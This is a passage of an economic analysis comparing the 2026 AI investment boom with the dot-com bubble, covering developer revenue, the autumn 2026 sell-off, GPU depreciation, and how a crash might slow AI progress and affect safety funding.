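Busy data centers are weak evidence of demand. GPUs can run at full capacity while serving people who pay nothing or training models that have not yet brought in revenue. An AI agent may also process many times more text than a chatbot does for the same customer. Usage figures can mislead investors, as claims about internet traffic did during the dot-com bubble. Revenue is better evidence if it comes from customers outside the AI industry.

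Anthropic has the strongest numbers. It put its annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a rate of almost $33 billion a year, according to The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an analysis of the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26. No dot-com company's revenue grew from $1 billion to $33 billion in under two years.

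Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its spending on computing (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion. Its official net loss of about $80 billion came mostly from revaluing notes that convert into shares, whose cost on paper rose with the company's value. Mowshowitz noted that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expected it to pick up again.

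Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are much larger than its revenue. Estimates of the total from its prospectus differ, probably because they count different contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, pointed to $441 billion, while Mowshowitz and Parekh put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure equals more than 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitments and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The fiber carriers also had fixed debts and revenue that could fall.

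OpenAI's recent figures are weaker. It ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. This could be a pause after rapid growth, or OpenAI could be losing customers to Anthropic, in which case total demand might still be rising. Either way, OpenAI needs its revenue to grow soon because it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

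OpenAI and Anthropic together take in at least $83 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, or about $123 billion a year if spread over six years. The two developers' revenue would cover about two-thirds of that annual cost, which excludes electricity and staff. This is only a rough test, because hyperscalers also use their data centers for their own products and sell computing power to many other customers, and the buildings last much longer than six years. Revenue growing at Anthropic's pace would soon close the gap. If it grew for a year at OpenAI's autumn pace, a large gap would remain, and the hyperscalers would have another year's spending to cover.

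### Startup funding and the Anthropic listing

In the 1990s, many internet companies went public early. The economist Jay Ritter counted 476 new listings in the United States in 1999, with an average first-day gain of about 71%.

AI startups have stayed private for longer and raised far more than dot-com startups did. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, which equals about 40% of all American venture investment from 1997 to 2000, adjusted for inflation. It still had $131 billion of that when it filed its prospectus. Webvan, by contrast, lost more in 2000 than it had raised by going public.

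Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 in the largest listing ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). With that much cash and positive cash flow, the company is unlikely to run out of money within months, as Pets.com did. But the dot-com money went to thousands of companies, most of which could fail without much effect on the others, whereas so much AI money has gone to Anthropic and OpenAI that serious trouble at either would hurt chipmakers, data center owners and lenders at once.

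### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI shares fell several times in 2026 before the larger drop in the autumn. In early June, chip companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value after Broadcom's sales forecast disappointed investors, according to Tech Times' *AI Chip Stock Selloff Erased $1 Trillion* (2026). The shares recovered, and the Nasdaq set a record in October.

The autumn sell-off began with company results. Alphabet dropped 13% on October 29, its worst day on record, after growth in search advertising slowed, as Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. Intel lost 29% the next day. On November 5, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, while Nvidia lost 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Nvidia fell another 14% on November 20, three days after reporting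 record revenue, and 7.8% on December 4.

The Wall Street Journal's *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compared how far several technology companies' share prices had fallen from their highs by the end of 2000 with how far they had fallen from their 2026 highs by late November. It found the two patterns remarkably similar.

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
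| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

These companies all survived the dot-com crash, so the table leaves out those whose shares went to zero. It also stops at the end of 2000, after which Cisco's shares lost roughly three-quarters of their remaining value. The two periods look less alike across the whole market. The Nasdaq was 51% below its peak at the end of 2000 and about 12% below on December 4, 2026. But the recent fall is only two months old, while the earlier one had lasted nine months by the end of 2000.

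Higher interest rates are one possible cause of the losses. Investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December, and the yield on ten-year government bonds is about 5%. By Pástor and Veronesi's reasoning, higher rates should hurt companies with uncertain growth the most. But bond yields fell on both November 5 and December 4, so rising yields cannot explain the losses on those days.

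Politics is a better explanation for the fall on November 5. Voters had just backed limits on data centers in the midterm elections, and Stanciuc linked the fall to this backlash. Yardeni called it "another speed bump, not a roadblock". Limits on building would cut the sales of chipmakers and power suppliers but could help companies that already own data centers by keeping capacity scarce.

Nvidia's reported profits are a large part of the case that AI is different, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission is examining the company's accounting, though an investigation does not prove wrongdoing. Huang stepped down as chief executive in the autumn and has since returned. On December 3, senators questioned him about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. The company's shares fell the next day on a report that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late, according to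 The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

By November 17 Oracle had lost about 65% from its 2025 high and CoreWeave more than 73%, while Nvidia was down about 35%, according to FX168's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026). Oracle and CoreWeave have both borrowed heavily to build data centers, and investors seem most worried about debts that only continued growth can repay. Lower share prices also make it harder for such companies to raise the money they need.

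AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology rose on December 4, which suggests that investors doubted AI more than the economy as a whole. Their doubts are not evidence that demand has fallen. Falling chip orders would be much stronger evidence of a bust than falling share prices, and they have not appeared in Nvidia's results. The company expects about $130 billion of revenue in its current quarter, up from $115.8 billion. However, Dario Perkins, a strategist at TS Lombard, warned in November that strong demand and rising profits had also comforted investors early in the 2000 crash.

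## The case that a crash would not stop the technology

Someone can believe that AI is a bubble and still expect it to transform the economy, because the internet did so after its own bubble burst in 2000. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who all want the spending to continue, have made versions of this argument.

### What Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg conceded

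Altman compared AI with the dot-com boom at a dinner with journalists in August 2025. "The internet was a really big deal. People got overexcited," he said, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Acknowledges AI Industry Is in a Bubble*. He called it "insane" that startups with "three people and an idea" were raising money at high valuations, and expected someone to lose "a phenomenal amount of money". But he thought AI would be a "huge net win for the economy". Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman said the same month that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

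Altman was more specific on November 16, 2026, when Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in a month. He told a Semafor conference that many chipmakers were "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run but doubted that supply would match it in the short run. If several suppliers are counting on the same orders, they are repeating the fiber carriers' mistake. Altman could also benefit from this warning because he buys chips, and suppliers who fear a glut are more likely to cut their prices.

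Bezos called AI "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles" in Turin on October 3, 2025. His examples were the 1990s biotech boom, which left behind life-saving drugs, and the fiber-optic cable that outlasted many of the companies that laid it, according to Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble*. Paoli (2025) reports in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* that he conceded investors were probably funding bad ideas along with good ones.

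In May 2026, Bezos told CNBC (2026) that if AI turned out to be a bubble, "you shouldn't worry about it", because "the good ideas will pay for all of the losers". Bezos is Amazon's executive chairman and sells Amazon shares to fund his other companies, including Prometheus, an AI company that investors value at $41 billion. He was promoting Prometheus at the Semafor conference the day after Altman spoke, according to 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI*.

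Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that a collapse was "definitely a possibility", based on the railroads and the dot-com boom. He said that in those cases companies borrowed too much or demand weakened, and the failed businesses left valuable assets behind. Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* that Zuckerberg would rather misspend "a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people. Meta had just promised to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Zuckerberg said that Meta would survive if AI disappointed, but that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to keep raising money.

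Altman and Bezos made a claim about society, while Zuckerberg mainly explained why the gamble made sense for Meta. None of them promised that investors would get their money back.

People with less at stake share part of this view. Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economist, told Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that AI was "probably a bubble" but also likely to raise productivity significantly.

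### What outlasted the dot-com crash

Most of the fiber laid in the boom was still there after its owners failed. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The next year a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $407 million. The new owner did not have to earn back what the network had cost to build, so it could sell capacity cheaply and still make money. Engineers could also raise the capacity of old fiber by replacing the equipment at each end. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and both relied on cheap long-distance bandwidth.

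Even with the leftover fiber, cable and telephone companies had to build or upgrade local connections to bring fast internet to homes. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with home broadband rose from about 3% in 2000 to 47% in 2007.

Internet use and online shopping kept growing during the bust. Pew found that 61% of American adults used the internet in 2003, up from about 52% in 2000. Online retail sales grew from about $28 billion in 2000 to $45 billion in 2002, by the Census Bureau's count, even as many online shops closed.

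Productivity also kept growing. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008) estimated how much information technology contributed to growth in output per hour.

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Share due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 43% |
| 1995–2000 | 2.7% | 59% |
| 2000–2006 | 2.5% | 38% |

Productivity growth barely slowed after the crash, although less of it came from information technology. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, found that it did slow later, before the 2008 financial crisis, mainly in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily.

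Many of the companies that profited most from the internet had not paid to build its networks. Google was private in 2000, and Facebook was not founded until 2004. Amazon survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price partly because it had borrowed about $670 million in February 2000, weeks before the market peaked. Consumers gained the most. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create.

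Bezos's claim that good ideas pay for the losers is therefore true of society but not of most investors. Global Crossing's lenders, for example, got nothing from Google's success. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) lists people who could lose money on AI without choosing to bet on it, including workers with retirement savings in index funds, pension plan members and holders of insurance annuities.

The economist Dean Baker also disputes that bubbles are useful. He argues that they send money to the wrong places, so the sooner one bursts the better. The internet's later success doesn't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how quickly it would have grown with steadier investment. The crash left cheap fiber, but it also led to cuts in telecom research.

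### Carlota Perez's model

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, gave the optimistic view its best-known theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identified five technological revolutions since 1771: mechanized industry, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computing. Each took roughly half a century to spread, in the same sequence:

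1. During installation, a new technology becomes cheap enough to attract entrepreneurs. Investors fund many competing companies and the infrastructure they need, and their early profits draw in speculators until prices lose touch with what the businesses earn.
2. A crash ends the speculation. In the turning point that follows, governments change the rules and established producers take over from financiers in deciding what to build.
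3. During deployment, businesses across the economy reorganize around the technology, using the infrastructure that the bubble paid for.

Perez dates the computing revolution from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. The dot-com boom was the peak of its installation phase, and the 2000 crash should have led to deployment. Perez argued in *The Double Bubble at the Turn of the Century* (2009) that cheap credit instead fed a second bubble, which burst in 2008. In her view, the full benefits never arrived because governments did not make the changes necessary for deployment.

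In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez argued that AI is part of the computing revolution rather than a new one, since it depends on the chips, software and networks that came before it. If she is right, AI could spread quickly, because businesses already have computers, cloud services and fast connections. But her model then gives no particular reason to expect a long boom after a crash, since computing has already had its turning point.

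If AI is a new revolution, then in Perez's model its largest benefits are still decades away and will come after a crash. But installation typically takes 20 to 30 years, and ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so a crash now would be early, and other bubbles could follow it. The scale of today's speculation looks more like installation than deployment, which is somewhat at odds with Perez's classification.

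The model is much less useful for forecasting. By Perez's dates, the turning point lasted about two years in the 1890s and 14 years in the United States after 1929. Five cases are also too few to show that a recovery always follows. Even in a random sample, if each technology had only a 55% chance of recovering, all five would recover about 5% of the time. The sample is not random, because Perez chose technologies that had already transformed the economy.

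A crash can still set a field back for a long time, as happened to AI itself. Companies spent heavily in the 1980s on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and funding for AI stayed weak for years. Today's AI is far more capable and has paying customers, so a collapse that complete is unlikely.

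### Fiber lasts for decades and GPUs do not

The main objection to the fiber comparison is that AI companies are spending much of their money on chips that lose value quickly. Fiber laid in 1999 could still carry video in 2015, but Nvidia releases faster GPUs almost every year. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked about the previous generation, called Hopper, that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

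The useful life of a GPU also determines how much profit its owner reports. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that bring in $30 billion a year after electricity and other running costs.

| In billions of dollars | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Reported profit per year | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| Total gain or loss over the chips' life | 80 | −10 |

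Assuming that the chips will last six years instead of three turns a reported loss into a profit without bringing in any more cash. If the company then has to scrap the chips after three years, it must write off the remaining $50 billion at once. Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

Companies disagree about how long servers will remain useful. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. In January 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. That same month Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

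Most GPUs probably do not wear out in three years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs in which faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 interruptions. If every fault had destroyed a GPU, about 9% would fail each year at that rate, and 57% would still work after six years. Many of these faults are repairable, so the true loss was probably smaller.

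Obsolescence is a bigger threat. Rental prices are the best evidence of it, because sellers of used data center GPUs rarely publish their sale prices. Renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour that year and around $2 by late 2024. At $2 an hour, an H100 rented 80% of the time brings in about $14,000 a year before running costs, so one bought for around $30,000 would take more than two years to pay for itself.

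However, CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that when the first contract for a batch of H100 chips ended, the company rented them out again for within 5% of the original price. Google said that month that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Computing power was still scarce in October 2026, when rivals were forming alliances to get more, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026). The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that bought GPUs because they could not rent enough.

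Old chips hold their value during a shortage. A crash would probably bring a glut and falling prices, as it did in telecom, but it could also slow the release of new chips, which would keep the old ones competitive for longer.

Old GPUs would still be worth running after a crash if someone bought them cheaply enough. Bezos told CNBC that energy typically makes up less than 15% of the total cost of a data center, because the chips are so expensive. A buyer who paid a tenth of the original price could therefore offer computing at a much lower price. This would resemble the reuse of fiber, but it would last a few years rather than decades.

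Other parts of the investment last longer. Buildings and power connections can serve several generations of chips, much as a trench could serve several generations of telecom equipment. A grid connection that took years to obtain might be a bankrupt data center's most valuable asset. Trained models do not wear out, though they do fall behind newer ones, and anyone can keep copying the models that developers have published. Engineers would take what they had learned to other employers.

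### How much a crash would slow AI

A crash would first affect companies that need outside money. *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that lenders to the AI industry were already growing more fearful in October 2026. Builders would finish some data centers and abandon others, and AI developers would have less to spend on training.

Research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, gives a rough idea of how a crash would affect progress. Epoch found in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase each year. Multiplying the two gives about a 13-fold yearly increase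 in "effective compute".

Suppose a crash froze training budgets, and computing power grew only 30% a year as chips became cheaper. Effective compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year, and progress that used to take one year would take almost two. If research on better methods also ran at half speed, because researchers had fewer GPUs for experiments, the same progress would take more than three years. A two-year freeze would therefore delay AI progress by about 12 to 17 months. This is only an illustration, and AI systems that speed up research could shorten the delay.

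In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker found that a lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power could matter much more. Under a projection with such a slowdown, AI reached month-long tasks about seven years later than the existing trend implied. They assumed that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to growth in computing power, and that AI research cannot accelerate itself without more computing power.

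Lower computing prices would offset some of the damage. If a developer's budget and the rental price of GPUs both halved, the developer could train as much as before. Developers with long contracts at boom prices would not benefit.

Weaker developers might merge or sell themselves to a hyperscaler. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection in 2024, and Google did a similar deal with Character.AI, so larger companies can absorb a struggling lab's researchers quickly. Alphabet and Meta could keep funding research from advertising, though shareholders might demand cuts. Chinese developers would lose some private investment too, but the state, which set up a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry in 2024, would probably continue its support. A crash centered on American companies could therefore narrow their lead.

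### Whether a slower pace would make AI safer

Nobody has seen a crash in an AI industry this advanced, so its effect on safety is largely conjecture. A crash could give researchers more time to learn how to control powerful systems, and legislators more time to pass laws, before those systems exist. It could also make GPUs cheaper, which would help universities and nonprofit groups, since they usually cannot afford many.

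Extra time helps only if safety work continues. If AI progress and safety research both slowed by half, researchers would have done no more safety work by the time AI reached any given level of capability.

A crash could also lead to new laws, but they might not be about safety. Within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which dealt with corporate accounting. After an AI crash, legislators might similarly focus on protecting investors, or see less need to regulate a technology that seemed to have failed.

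Companies that need to save money may cut safety staff, whose work rarely brings in revenue. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023 while laying off 10,000 people, though it kept its Office of Responsible AI. A developer short of cash would also have more reason to release a model early. Investors seem to dislike caution. The Nasdaq fell 147 points on September 14, 2026, after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. The drop was well under 1%, but a company close to running out of money could not easily ignore even a small reaction.

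Philanthropic money for safety research also depends partly on technology shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is in the company, and OpenAI's charitable foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI in 2025. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants, including grants for AI safety, and some researchers lost funding they had been promised.
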